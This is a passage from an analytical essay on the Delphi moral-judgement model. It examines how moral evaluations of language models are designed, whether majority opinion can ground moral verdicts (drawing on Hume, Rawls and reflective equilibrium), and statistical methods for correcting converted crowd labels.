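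The probe is unusual because its answer key is a moral standard that the researchers chose openly. Jiang and colleagues say they use "top-down" standards to evaluate Delphi, and they count the majority vote behind their test labels as another. For anyone who accepts the Declaration, the probe bears directly on whether Delphi's verdicts are right, not just on whether they match popular opinion. But it sets only a minimum, because a model could give the right answer about women's right to equal pay and still output "it's okay" for a remark implying that women are less qualified, which is the kind of remark SBIC was supposed to help with.

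### Newer research on moral tests

Researchers have since raised similar doubts about moral tests of language models in general. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it produces them on the basis of the considerations that matter morally. The paper recommends adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, alongside tests that look for success. Delphi's answer about torturing a cat unobserved is the kind of failure an adversarial test can find, because whether anyone sees the act shouldn't affect the verdict.

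*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) uses Delphi as an example of predicting verdicts without moral competence. It compares Delphi to a system trained to predict how people answer mathematics questions, which would learn common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and be marked correct for repeating them. The comparison is only partly fair to Delphi, because its developers set out to predict people's judgements, but it fully applies to anyone who treats the 92.8% as a measure of how often Delphi is morally right.

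Most evaluations still test whether a model can predict verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' opinions. Only 28 checked whether judgements were consistent across similar cases, and 3 checked whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict.

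Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, moral tests shouldn't assume a single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree. They add that combining people's judgements can produce an inconsistent answer key. Suppose three raters judge whether a post is insulting, whether posting insults is wrong, and whether posting this one is wrong, and that nothing else about the post is objectionable.

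| | The post is insulting | Posting insults is wrong | Posting this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another, so a model that reasons consistently must get at least one of the three items wrong.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. That is a sensible way to test a moral adviser, though somebody still has to decide which verdicts count as reasonable. Their proposal is a weaker objection to tests of what most people think, because a good survey can establish that even when people disagree.

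The choice of test material can also change the results. Kilov and colleagues compared answers from six language models with answers from members of the public. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 people looked at pairs of answers and said which was better at tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. One experiment used 12 scenarios from published datasets, including *Moral Stories*. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The other experiment used 12 new scenarios that contained irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. Three models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the morally relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score means that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time.

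These models are also out of date, and the experiments have other limits. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, which set a higher standard than a typical member of the public would meet. The raters were mostly from North America in one experiment and from Britain in the other, so the scenarios may not explain the whole change. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new scenarios, which could mean either that their training doesn't help with such cases or that ordinary raters don't recognise when it does.

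Still, the result is a reason for caution about tests like Delphi's, which leave the model even less to identify. In an item such as "ignoring a phone call if the phone call is urgent", whoever wrote it has already picked out the urgency from the other details of the situation.

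## From what people judge to what is right

Suppose researchers asked a large random sample of US adults whether it is wrong to post the remark about not lowering standards to hire more women, and 90% said yes. Claim 3 would then be about as secure as a survey can make it. Claim 4, that posting the remark is wrong, still wouldn't follow without a premise about how opinion bears on right and wrong.

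### Hume's argument

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality tend to begin with claims about what is and then switch, without explanation, to claims about what ought to be. On the usual reading, he meant that nobody can simply deduce a statement of moral obligation from statements of fact (*David Hume*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. This one fails that test:

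- 90% of US adults think that posting the remark is wrong.
- Therefore, posting the remark is wrong.

The other 10% can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Raising the figure to 99% makes no difference. Neither does adding that everyone in the sample thought hard before answering, since that is only a further fact about the respondents. (There are trivial exceptions. "90% condemn it" does entail "either 90% condemn it or it is wrong", but that tells nobody how to act.)

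One more premise makes the argument valid:

- 90% of US adults think that posting the remark is wrong.
- Whatever at least 90% of US adults think is wrong is wrong.
- Therefore, posting the remark is wrong.

The survey supports only the first of these premises. A second survey asking whether people accept the bridging premise wouldn't help, because its result would be another fact about opinion and would need its own bridging premise.

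A developer could draw a weaker conclusion, that the survey makes it *probable* that posting the remark is wrong. Qu writes in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that most interpreters think Hume either ruled out logical inferences from "is" to "ought" or only raised difficulties that people can overcome. Qu argues, by comparison with Hume's argument about induction, that Hume ruled out every form of such inference. Whoever is right about Hume, the weaker conclusion has the same gap, because nobody can work out how likely the majority is to be right without assuming something about how often majorities are right on such questions.

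### Three premises that could bridge the gap

Someone who wants to treat shared opinion as a guide to morality has at least three premises to choose from:

- *Relativism:* an act is wrong in a society if most of its members think it is wrong.
- *Evidence:* if most people think an act is wrong, that is a reason to believe that it is.
- *Fairness:* where people disagree about morality, a system that affects all of them should follow the views that most of them share.

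The anti-Roma majorities that Talat and colleagues mention are a good test case. In a hypothetical town, 80% of residents think it is wrong to rent a flat to a Roma family.

If the relativist premise is true, a landlord who lets the flat does wrong, at least in that town. Many people would reject the premise for this reason alone. A cultural relativist can accept the result, or can reply that a society's morality lies in its deeper commitments, such as equal treatment, which these residents fail to apply to their Roma neighbours. This reply makes relativism more attractive but surveys less useful, because counting verdicts on particular acts doesn't reveal which commitments are deeper. Under relativism, whether letting the flat is wrong also depends on where someone draws the boundary of a "society". The town belongs to a country where most people may disagree with its verdict, and it contains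 a Roma community that surely does.

Moral realists have to reject the relativist premise, since for them moral truth doesn't depend on opinion, but they can accept the one about evidence. Jiang and colleagues mention this option and compare it to averaging many guesses of the number of marbles in a jar. How much evidence an opinion provides depends on how differently people respond to wrong acts and innocent ones. In terms of odds,

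odds that the act is wrong, given that most condemn it = prior odds × P(most condemn it | wrong) / P(most condemn it | not wrong).

Suppose the prior odds that an act is wrong are even. If the majority condemns 90% of wrong acts and 10% of innocent ones, its condemnation raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But in the town, the majority might condemn 90% of the wrong acts that benefit Roma people and 80% of the innocent ones. Its condemnation then raises the odds only to 9 to 8, a probability of about 53%, barely above the prior 50%.

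So a realist can keep the premise and still discount the town's verdict. It is hard to know when to do so, because estimating those percentages requires an independent idea of which acts are innocent, and counting opinions doesn't provide one. Peter Singer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, has a broader doubt of this kind. He thinks people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because humans evolved to react strongly to close-up violence, and that this has no bearing on whether it is worse than killing from a distance. If people would recoil whether or not it is worse, the ratio is close to one even for judgements that nearly everyone shares.

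Error theorists reject both premises. They hold that all claims of moral wrongness are false, so they think there is no moral truth that people's opinions could be evidence of.

The fairness premise avoids most of this dispute because it concerns how to treat people who disagree, not what makes an act wrong, so realists and relativists can both accept it. It also fits one reason Jiang and colleagues give for learning from examples, which is that scientists alone should not choose the principles for everyone else.

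Even so, if a letting agency's software followed the town's 80%, it would shut Roma families out of housing, and few defenders of majority rule would call that fair. They usually add that a majority may not vote away a minority's basic rights. That limit is sensible, but someone has to decide what those rights are by some means other than a head count. In a fair vote, people also know what they are voting on, but nobody told the workers who wrote rules of thumb that they were setting policy for a machine. Talat and colleagues call a moral model built from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion without giving anyone a say or a way to object.

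In his later work, the philosopher John Rawls describes a more demanding version of the fairness idea, which he calls an overlapping consensus. People with very different religious and philosophical outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. An 80% majority that shares one prejudice is not an overlapping consensus.

Even if the fairness premise is true, it shows only that the *system* should treat posting the remark as unacceptable. That could be enough for a content filter, which has to apply some rule to everybody. But it doesn't establish claim 4, because a person can think it fair for a forum to follow its members' views and still think the members are mistaken.

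### When moral opinion changes

Majorities have been badly wrong before. Talat and colleagues cite the 19th-century defence of slavery and 20th-century homophobia, and quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief nobody in one age could escape may seem "so palpable an absurdity" to a later one. They expect future generations to say the same of some present views. They argue that societies change their moral views through debate and dissent, so a model that turns the average of current opinion into verdicts leaves out the process that could correct that opinion.

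The relativist premise faces a serious objection. It implies that in a society where most people approved of slavery, the first abolitionists were mistaken about right and wrong, and their view became true only once they had persuaded enough people. Someone who accepts the evidence premise can more naturally say that the old majority was mistaken, but then needs a reason to trust the present one. One plausible reason is that the debate may have improved, because the descendants of enslaved people can now take part in it and surveys include their answers. But this reason depends on who was heard and what arguments they made, and a dataset of verdicts contains neither.

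Jiang and colleagues agree that morality changes. They call Delphi a snapshot of its training data, warn against letting old data shape the future, and want such models to be updated continually. Updating would deal with stale labels, but a model that matches majority opinion will always lag behind reformers. When 5% of people object to a practice, the model outputs "it's okay", and it keeps doing so until most people object.

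A model that reports the majority view as a plain verdict might also slow reformers down. Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri for the point that people condemn an action more readily when they think others generally avoid it. If many people consulted such a model, some would adjust their opinions to match, and the next round of labels would partly reflect the model's influence. The size of this effect would depend on how many people used the model and how much they trusted it. Opinion polls carry some of the same risk, but dissenters who see a poll reporting 5% dissent at least learn that others share their view.

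Talat and colleagues also think that debate needs somebody who can answer for a view. One can ask a crowdworker why she thinks an act is wrong, and she may change her mind. Delphi's verdict combines many people's answers into one that perhaps none of them holds, and nobody is responsible for defending it. If a larger system used such verdicts internally, the people it affected might never learn that a moral judgement was involved. European data protection law gives people some right to challenge automated decisions, but that right is hard to use against a judgement they don't know about.

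### Is Delphi descriptive?

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as only reporting opinion, and if that is all it does, they don't need any of the three premises. Talat and colleagues reply that Delphi can't only report opinion, because moral judgements rank actions as better or worse, which makes any model that outputs them normative, whatever its makers say. They add that if the aim were to describe people's ethics, the developers should have justified their method by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments, as a social scientist would.

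The earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, offers some evidence about what the developers intended. In the 2021 paper on Delphi, three of the developers marked outputs that they considered "approximately correct", including advice on health. They also named "Judge" as the last of four stages in a machine ethics system. Neither detail is conclusive. For example, "correct" could mean that an output correctly predicts what people would say. But the natural way to check such a prediction is to ask people, and the developers relied on their own opinions.

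In 2022, Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from thousands of people since 1981 and reports the dominant answers by country and region. The survey's administrators don't endorse the opinions they report, and Jiang and colleagues think Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. Saying that everyone should *follow* those opinions "requires additional arguments", which they do not give. They do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions for people.

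They are right that reporting a norm differs from endorsing it. Travellers who read in a guidebook that it's rude to eat with the left hand will understand this as information about local custom. Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that providing an ethical judgement is normative regardless of context, because context is often how listeners know which kind of claim they are hearing. They also seem to conflate two ways of being normative, reinforcing a norm and making a moral claim. A poll reporting that "62% of respondents disapprove" can reinforce a norm by making it better known, but it makes no moral claim.

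But the World Values Survey reports what share of people in a named country gave a particular answer to a question they were asked. Delphi outputs "it's wrong", with no population, date or percentage, usually about a situation that no worker has seen. Jiang and colleagues give "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of descriptive ethics and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of prescriptive ethics, and Delphi's outputs have the prescriptive form.

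The presentation of the public demo did little to correct this. The name Delphi refers to an oracle. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, recount that the Allen Institute first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards made users tick three boxes before they could ask anything. They feared that people who weren't trying to catch Delphi out would still grant it some moral authority. In one of their examples, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. This is absurdly indulgent towards the rich if it is read as a moral opinion, but if it is read as a prediction, it is probably just inaccurate, since it is hard to believe that most Americans approve of spending $15 million.

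An output such as "most US crowdworkers would probably call this wrong" would make it clear, without reducing accuracy, that the model is describing what people judge. For posts like those in SBIC, though, even that statement would lack support.

How developers use the outputs also matters. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to rank a story-writing model's candidate sentences, and the model continued with the most morally positive one. Human raters scored these stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for their treatment of other people than stories written with the best alternative methods. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. In these cases the software acts on Delphi's verdicts rather than presenting them as a report about Americans, so its developers are relying on some bridging premise, most plausibly the one about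 fairness. That premise is easy to defend for a five-sentence story, but it would need a much better defence in software that screens tenants.

On balance, the developers can fairly call Delphi's training descriptive, except for the items where they supplied the moral judgement themselves. Talat and colleagues are right about how the outputs look to users. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues come closer to presenting Delphi in a way that fits its training. They introduce it as a system for predicting the moral judgements of US participants, and write that it certainly isn't ready to be an authoritative guide. They leave open whether a successor should ever give people moral advice.

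### What Rawls asked of his judges

Allen and Karlan also complained that the 2021 paper dismissed the use of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and ignored two decades of work on combining principles with learning from cases. (Allen had co-written a well-known book on the subject.) The later versions cite that work, state that machine morality needs both principles and learning from cases, and present Delphi as a large-scale implementation of an idea from Rawls.

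The idea comes from Rawls's 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. Jiang and colleagues summarise it as showing many situations to a variety of people and looking for common patterns in their judgements. That summary is roughly right, but Rawls was strict about whose judgements to use. He wanted principles that could reasonably settle conflicts between people's interests, and he thought the best evidence for them was the "considered judgements" of "competent judges". He set four conditions for the judges and seven for the judgements.

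| Rawls's condition | How crowd labels compare |
|---|---|
| *The judge* has at least normal intelligence | Probably met |
| knows how the world works, and the facts of the case | Workers know the world, but saw only a post, a phrase or a few sentences |
| looks for reasons on each side, keeps an open mind and allows for her own biases | Unknown, since a label doesn't show how she reached it |
| understands all the interests at stake, from experience or imagination | Unknown, and harder for a pool with little variety |
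| *The judgement* can't bring bad consequences on the judge | Mostly met, since the people in the case can't retaliate |
| brings the judge no personal gain | Mostly met, since her pay doesn't depend on which side she takes |
| is about a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Most cases are ordinary, but many are invented or very general |
| follows a careful inquiry and a hearing for everyone concerned | Not met |
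| feels certain to the judge | Mostly unknown, and SBIC's test labels even count "maybe" towards "offensive" |
| is stable, so that competent judges agree at different times and places | Unknown for most rules of thumb, which came from one worker each |
| does not come from consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | Probably met for quick answers, but not for converted labels |

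Crowd labels do well on impartiality, because a stranger judging a quarrel has less to gain than a neighbour would. Their most damaging failure is that annotators don't inquire into the facts. Rawls thought that somebody who doesn't know the relevant facts can reach a just decision only by chance.

The SBIC conversion most clearly breaks the condition about principles. Rawls wanted to test principles against judgements, and he saw that the test would be circular if people had used the principles to reach the judgements. The developers labelled the SBIC items "bad" by applying the principle that it is bad to post anything offensive or lewd. Those labels can't support that principle, since they would fit it even if every worker thought it false.

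Rawls also refused to define competent judges by their opinions or by their race or class. He would therefore have objected to picking workers for their liberal views, as reportedly happened with SBIC. A random sample of the public wouldn't satisfy him either, since it would include people who know nothing about the case or have no interest in being fair.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in such studies. They answer that research has shown these methods to be reliable for describing patterns of moral judgement. That is a good answer if the goal is description. Rawls had a different goal, which is why he put so much effort into deciding whose judgements counted.

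Once he had suitable judgements, Rawls looked for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. The principles had to be few, general, and simple enough for an ordinary person to use. Delphi isn't an explication, because it reproduces verdicts using 11 billion parameters that nobody can apply by hand or debate. At most, it could help a researcher search for one.

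Rawls treated an explication's principles as candidates that still had to be tested. He asked whether competent judges would come to accept the principles after open discussion, and whether the principles could settle cases that had divided people. He also asked whether people would keep a principle and give up a judgement when the two conflicted. For example, people often blame others for traits they couldn't have avoided, but many withdraw the blame when someone points out that this is unfair. To that extent, the principle has proved more trustworthy than the judgement.

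Jiang and colleagues credit Rawls with adding top-down principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to guard against shared prejudice. He developed the idea much further there, but principles could already overturn judgements in his 1951 paper. That paper also has an example similar to the prejudiced town. The Inquisition defended its treatment of heretics by claiming that their teaching would lead other people to damnation. Rawls replies that one may restrict somebody for the sake of others only if there is evidence that those others would otherwise suffer, and there was no such evidence. A survey at the time might well have found broad support for the Inquisition, but his procedure gives that support little weight because people who believe in a harm without evidence don't meet his standard for reasonable judges.

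### Reflective equilibrium

*Reflective equilibrium*, the method Rawls set out in 1971, is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgements and looks for principles that would explain them. When the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and she continues until they agree.

In the *narrow* version of reflective equilibrium, a person changes her initial judgements only slightly. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* likens the result to a grammar, because it sets out the rules behind her moral sense much as a grammar does for her speech. In the *wide* version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from other fields, and she may have to abandon any of her judgements.

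Talat and colleagues argue that a moral model shouldn't learn from conflicting judgements. They expect conflicts in a record of opinion, but say that a system of norms containing them contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues call this objection a philosophical mistake. They argue that a finished moral theory must be consistent but its starting points needn't be, just as scientists can begin with conflicting measurements. They are right about starting points, but they also concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way moral theories require.

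Reflective equilibrium involves adjustment in both directions, but training only changes the model to fit the labels and never changes a label to fit a principle. If 50,000 labels reflect a prejudice, training rewards Delphi for learning it. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi doesn't adjust in both directions, and in 2025 they tested a hybrid version that adds explicit moral rules.

Whether a dataset like the Norm Bank could even be the starting point depends partly on which judgements the method should admit. David Lewis would admit any opinion and sort through them in later reflection. Rawls's 1971 conditions are looser than his 1951 ones, but they still require the person judging to be reasonably well informed, calm, and without a stake in the outcome. Workers who judged a single phrase are often not well enough informed. Rawls also discarded judgements that people made with little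 confidence, though other philosophers think this excludes too much. For example, someone with far-right convictions may be only weakly inclined towards equality, but that inclination could be the judgement most worth keeping.

It also matters whose judgements are used. The method is usually for one person working out her own views, whereas crowd labels are other people's judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to make the method more public. Savulescu and colleagues use survey data. Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, then revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Baderin proposes that philosophers use the public's judgements about particular cases but not their theories. One advantage is that most members of the public, unlike philosophers, haven't already shaped their judgements to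 suit a theory.

A well-made dataset could play this last role. A philosopher who thinks that lying is always wrong could look up what thousands of people said about lies told to spare a friend's feelings, and ask whether they had noticed something she had missed. She could still reject their view, but she would have to explain why. For this to work, the labels must be judgements that people actually made about cases they understood, and converted SBIC labels are not. She could still use the original ratings as facts about what gives offence.

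Even a perfect equilibrium might not establish claim 4. Richard Brandt objected that being confident of a judgement doesn't make it credible, so a person could end up with a coherent fiction. Someone certain that random killing is a duty, for example, could find principles to match. Defenders answer that wide reflection exposes beliefs to so many arguments that those that survive gain some credibility. But T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's best-known defenders, accepts that a well-informed person can search conscientiously for equilibrium and still reach unjustified principles.

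So the method needs a bridging premise too. A realist can say that careful reflection is evidence of moral truth. A constructivist, who thinks moral truths depend in some way on practical reasoning, can say that suitable reflection helps settle what is right. Jiang and colleagues correctly point out that the method suits either view. Both versions of the premise are more plausible than one about raw majorities, because they give weight to people's reasons and allow for mistakes. But neither lends much support to a verdict that nobody has reflected on.

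### Learning norms by luck

*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) argues that any system that learns its norms purely from data depends on *epistemic luck*. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and within hours was posting abuse about feminism and transgender people. Tay would have posted better things if its users had behaved better, but it had no way to tell good lessons from bad ones. Olson counts Delphi among the systems with this weakness. If Delphi's labels happen to be morally right, its verdicts will mostly be correct, but only because its data were good.

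If a second Delphi were trained on the Norm Bank with every moral label reversed, it might take a little longer to train, because its starting model already associates cruelty with condemnation. But it would probably score well on a test set with reversed labels, and nothing in the training procedure would mark it as the worse model. The developers chose SBIC with racism and sexism in mind, so the Norm Bank wasn't left wholly to chance. But that choice reflects their own moral judgement, and the model would have learned just as readily from data chosen with worse judgement.

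Olson's remedy is to give a system some basic moral principles and have it check what it learns against them. He calls this the *norm grounding problem*. If a Twitter user writes that people should hate Jews, the system can record that some people think so but reject the claim because it conflicts with a principle about the worth of human beings. The system thus separates what a population thinks should be done from what should be done, a distinction that Delphi's outputs blur.

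Olson also proposes a test based on Turiel's work with children. Developers would train a system on correct labels and then on the reverse of those labels. The system should change its verdicts on conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, because conventions depend on what people accept, but it should keep its verdicts on moral matters, such as hitting somebody with a bat. He expects a purely data-driven model to fail because it would reverse both kinds of verdict.

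The test would be informative, but it needs an agreed list of which norms are moral, and psychologists dispute where that line falls. It also needs correct moral labels, so the developers would have to make the judgements that learning from the public was supposed to spare them. People depend on luck as well, since a child who grows up among slaveholders will probably absorb their views. Olson wants the ability to question what one has learned, as some of those children later did.

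The strongest difficulty, which Olson raises himself, is that principles engineers write into a system rest on the engineers' authority, much as divine commands rest on God's, so the system may simply be relying on different people. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of a particular society, though he takes the worry seriously. Abstraction is only a partial answer, because many slaveholders would have agreed that it is wrong to harm innocent people but denied that slavery harmed anyone or that enslaved people counted. A system that rejected all labels contrary to its principles would also reject the judgements of reformers who were right, unless people could still revise those principles when a well-considered judgement counted against them.

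## Collecting and correcting labels for a normative use

The simplest way to find out whether people think it was wrong to post something is to ask them. A team that can't ask about every post can use a few new answers to correct the old labels. It can also repair the trained model, or write down a standard and label posts by it.

### Asking the moral question directly

A form for this purpose could show a post, describe who wrote it and who would read it, and then include the question "Was it wrong to post this?" The possible answers would be "wrong", "not wrong", "not a moral matter" and "I'd need to know more". An answer of "wrong" is direct evidence for claim 2, that a rater thinks posting it is wrong, and a proper sample of raters would provide evidence for claim 3. Another reason to ask directly is that Balagopalan and colleagues' models predicted verdicts better when they were trained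 on verdicts.

Raters can answer "not a moral matter" for items about soy milk or allergies, and "I'd need to know more" for an item about a man selling concert tickets that he may or may not have. Developers should keep both answers separate from "not wrong". Suppose that four raters out of ten answer "wrong", three "not wrong" and three "not a moral matter". "Wrong" is then the most common answer, and 57% of the raters who treated the question as moral chose it, but only 40% of all raters did.

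Some datasets come close to this design. For *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), raters saw about 2,200 actions, each with an image of the setting. Five people judged each action morally appropriate, morally inappropriate or physically impossible, and explained why. Other workers then reviewed the explanations, and the researchers dropped judgements whose explanations made no sense, such as approving of an action because "reading a book is always great", whatever the picture shows. Explanations help researchers see which question a rater was really answering. But a reviewer might reject an explanation because she finds the moral view behind it strange, so this check could remove dissenting judgements as well as careless ones.

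The "impossible" option doesn't help a rater who thinks an act is unwise but not immoral. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which also uses images for context, asks raters in the United States and Britain "How morally acceptable is this action?" That question is close to the target claim too, but it assumes that every action is a moral matter.

Asking annotators directly for moral judgements may cost less than expected. At 30 seconds an answer and $15 an hour, collecting five new answers for each of the 28,242 SBIC items in the Norm Bank (141,210 answers) would cost about $17,700 before platform fees. Doing the same for the whole Norm Bank would cost about $1 million.

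Asking more detailed questions about each scenario limits how many scenarios an annotator can cover. The annotators for *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) chose between two actions in a dilemma, said whether they would consider an alternative, and rated how much various principles had influenced them. They also filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values. With eight questions per scenario, each annotator could cover only a few scenarios, so the researchers also ran a short version that asked only for the choice of action.

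### Estimating the error from a small sample

To correct old labels, a team needs some posts that have both the original kind of label and a moral judgement. Collecting two answers about the same text is practical on a large scale. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 17,280 participants each rated the toxicity of 20 comments and also said whether they were comfortable seeing them online. Neither question was about wrongness, but the same design would work for a question about offence and a question about wrongness.

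With both answers, the team can estimate P(target | source), the probability that raters call a post wrong given its old rating. In the invented example of 1,000 posts, this was 0.7 for offensive posts and 0.05 for the rest. Weighting these by the share of posts in each group gives

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31,

which is the true rate of wrongdoing. The converted labels had put it at 0.40.

For a corpus of 100,000 posts with the same proportions, direct answers about 200 offensive and 200 inoffensive posts would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. A team that ignored the old ratings would need about 840 randomly chosen posts for the same margin. Using the offensiveness ratings therefore saves more than half of the work, even though converting them outright gave the wrong rate.

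The calculation gives every offensive post the same 70% chance of being morally wrong, so it doesn't show which 120 of the 400 are mislabelled. Separate estimates for slurs, sexual jokes and friendly swearing would narrow the search, but each group needs its own sample.

The probabilities also have to hold for the posts the team wants to describe. If offensive posts on an ordinary feed are milder than those in SBIC, perhaps only 40% of them are wrong. On the feed where one post in ten is offensive, 8.5% of all posts would then be wrong, rather than the 11.5% calculated from the SBIC figures.

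### Training on corrected labels

The same probabilities can serve as training weights. Each offensive post goes into the training data twice, once as "wrong" with a weight of 0.7 and once as "not wrong" with a weight of 0.3. Inoffensive posts get weights of 0.05 and 0.95. With this *reweighting*, the model no longer learns to treat a 70% chance that a post is wrong as a certainty.

Reweighting works poorly for friendly swearing, which in the earlier example 90% of raters marked as offensive and 20% thought wrong. A model trained on the reweighted labels learns a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635 that the swearing is wrong. This is closer to 0.2 than the original 0.9 was, but "wrong" is still the more likely verdict.

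*Noise-corrected training* treats the offensiveness rating as a garbled version of the moral answer and uses the small sample to measure the garbling. In the 1,000 posts, raters found 280 of the 310 wrong posts offensive (90.3%), along with 120 of the other 690 (17.4%). If the model gives a post the probability *w* of being wrong, the chance of an offensive rating should be

*r* = 0.903*w* + 0.174(1 − *w*).

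During training, the developer compares *r* with the recorded ratings. Afterwards, the developer drops the formula and uses *w* as the model's moral estimate. In the example of the imaginary computer fault that reversed 15% of answers at random, a model trained this way on enough data would recover the raters' real answers.

The method assumes that the chance of an offensive rating depends only on whether the post is wrong, not on what kind of post it is. Friendly swearing violates this assumption. Setting *r* to 0.9 and solving for *w* gives 0.996, so the model rates friendly swearing as almost certainly wrong, though only one rater in five thinks it is. For these posts, the uncorrected labels would be better. Separate garbling rates for friendly swearing would fix this, but a developer who knows that the category is a problem could ask raters directly whether such posts are wrong.

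### Prediction-powered inference

For estimating an overall rate, statisticians have a method that requires much less faith in the old labels. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives its basic form as

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

Here f is the prediction for a post. The first sum covers N posts that nobody has judged directly, and the second covers n posts for which the team also has a trusted answer, Y. The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it by the average error on the n posts. Converted labels can serve as the predictions. If the rate of wrongdoing in these labels is 40% on the N posts, and is nine points too high on the n posts, the estimate is 31%.

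*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are biased. A tuned version multiplies the predictions by a factor λ, so a team can rely on them less when they are poor. With a suitable λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the sample alone.

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) points to research showing that the gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the predictions and the direct answers. When predictions are plentiful, the best choice of λ reduces the number of direct answers needed to 1 − ρ² times the original. In the 1,000-post example ρ is about 0.69, so the team needs roughly half as many. If ρ were 0.3, it would need only 9% fewer.

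The sample has to be drawn at random from the same material as the other posts, and the predictions have to be independent of it. A developer who trains a classifier on 400 direct answers and then tests it on the same 400 will undercount its errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that researchers who treat predictions as trusted answers when planning a study will collect too small a sample.

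A team may prefer to spend its money on the posts it is least sure about. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods that do this and then weight each answer by the inverse of the post's chance of selection. An answer about a post with a 5% chance counts 20 times, and one about a post with a 50% chance counts twice. Ordinary confidence intervals can also mislead if the team keeps looking at the results and stops when it likes them, so these methods need intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops.

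This approach could estimate how often Delphi agrees with people's direct moral judgements, which its test on the Norm Bank can't. Suppose Delphi matches the converted labels on 93% of a large set of posts. Suppose also that people have judged 500 of those posts directly, and that on these Delphi matches 94% of the converted labels but only 84% of the direct answers. Subtracting this 10-point gap from 93% gives a corrected accuracy of 83%. The correction doesn't change Delphi's verdicts on individual posts, and if the direct answers come from an unrepresentative group, the corrected figure will reflect that group's judgements.

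### Delphi+ and the raters who saw its answers

Jiang and colleagues tried to repair Delphi by adding data. For the new model, Delphi+, they used 78,131 questions from the public demo, of which about 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained Delphi+ on these judgements and the Norm Bank, so the data still included all the converted SBIC labels.

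Delphi+ made about half as many errors as Delphi on the human rights statements. When the statements used "should", the error rate was 0.2% for Delphi and 0.1% for Delphi+, a difference of only about eight statements.

Showing annotators the model's answer saves effort, but it changes the question they answer from "Is this act wrong?" to "Is this answer incorrect?" Someone who would have called an act slightly bad may leave "it's okay" uncorrected. Suppose an annotator would have answered differently from Delphi on 20% of the questions, but accepts a third of those answers anyway. About 7% of her recorded judgements are then Delphi's rather than her own. An annotator who thinks her job is to find mistakes might instead correct too many answers.

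The first kind of bias would pull the new labels towards the old model's views, including its prejudices, so it would tend to hide an improvement. It can't easily explain the fall in human rights errors, because the researchers chose the correct answers for that test themselves. The improvement is probably real, though independent labels might have produced a larger one. Jiang and colleagues could have measured this bias by hiding Delphi's answer from a random half of the annotators and comparing how often the two halves agreed with it.

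### Delphi with ten moral rules

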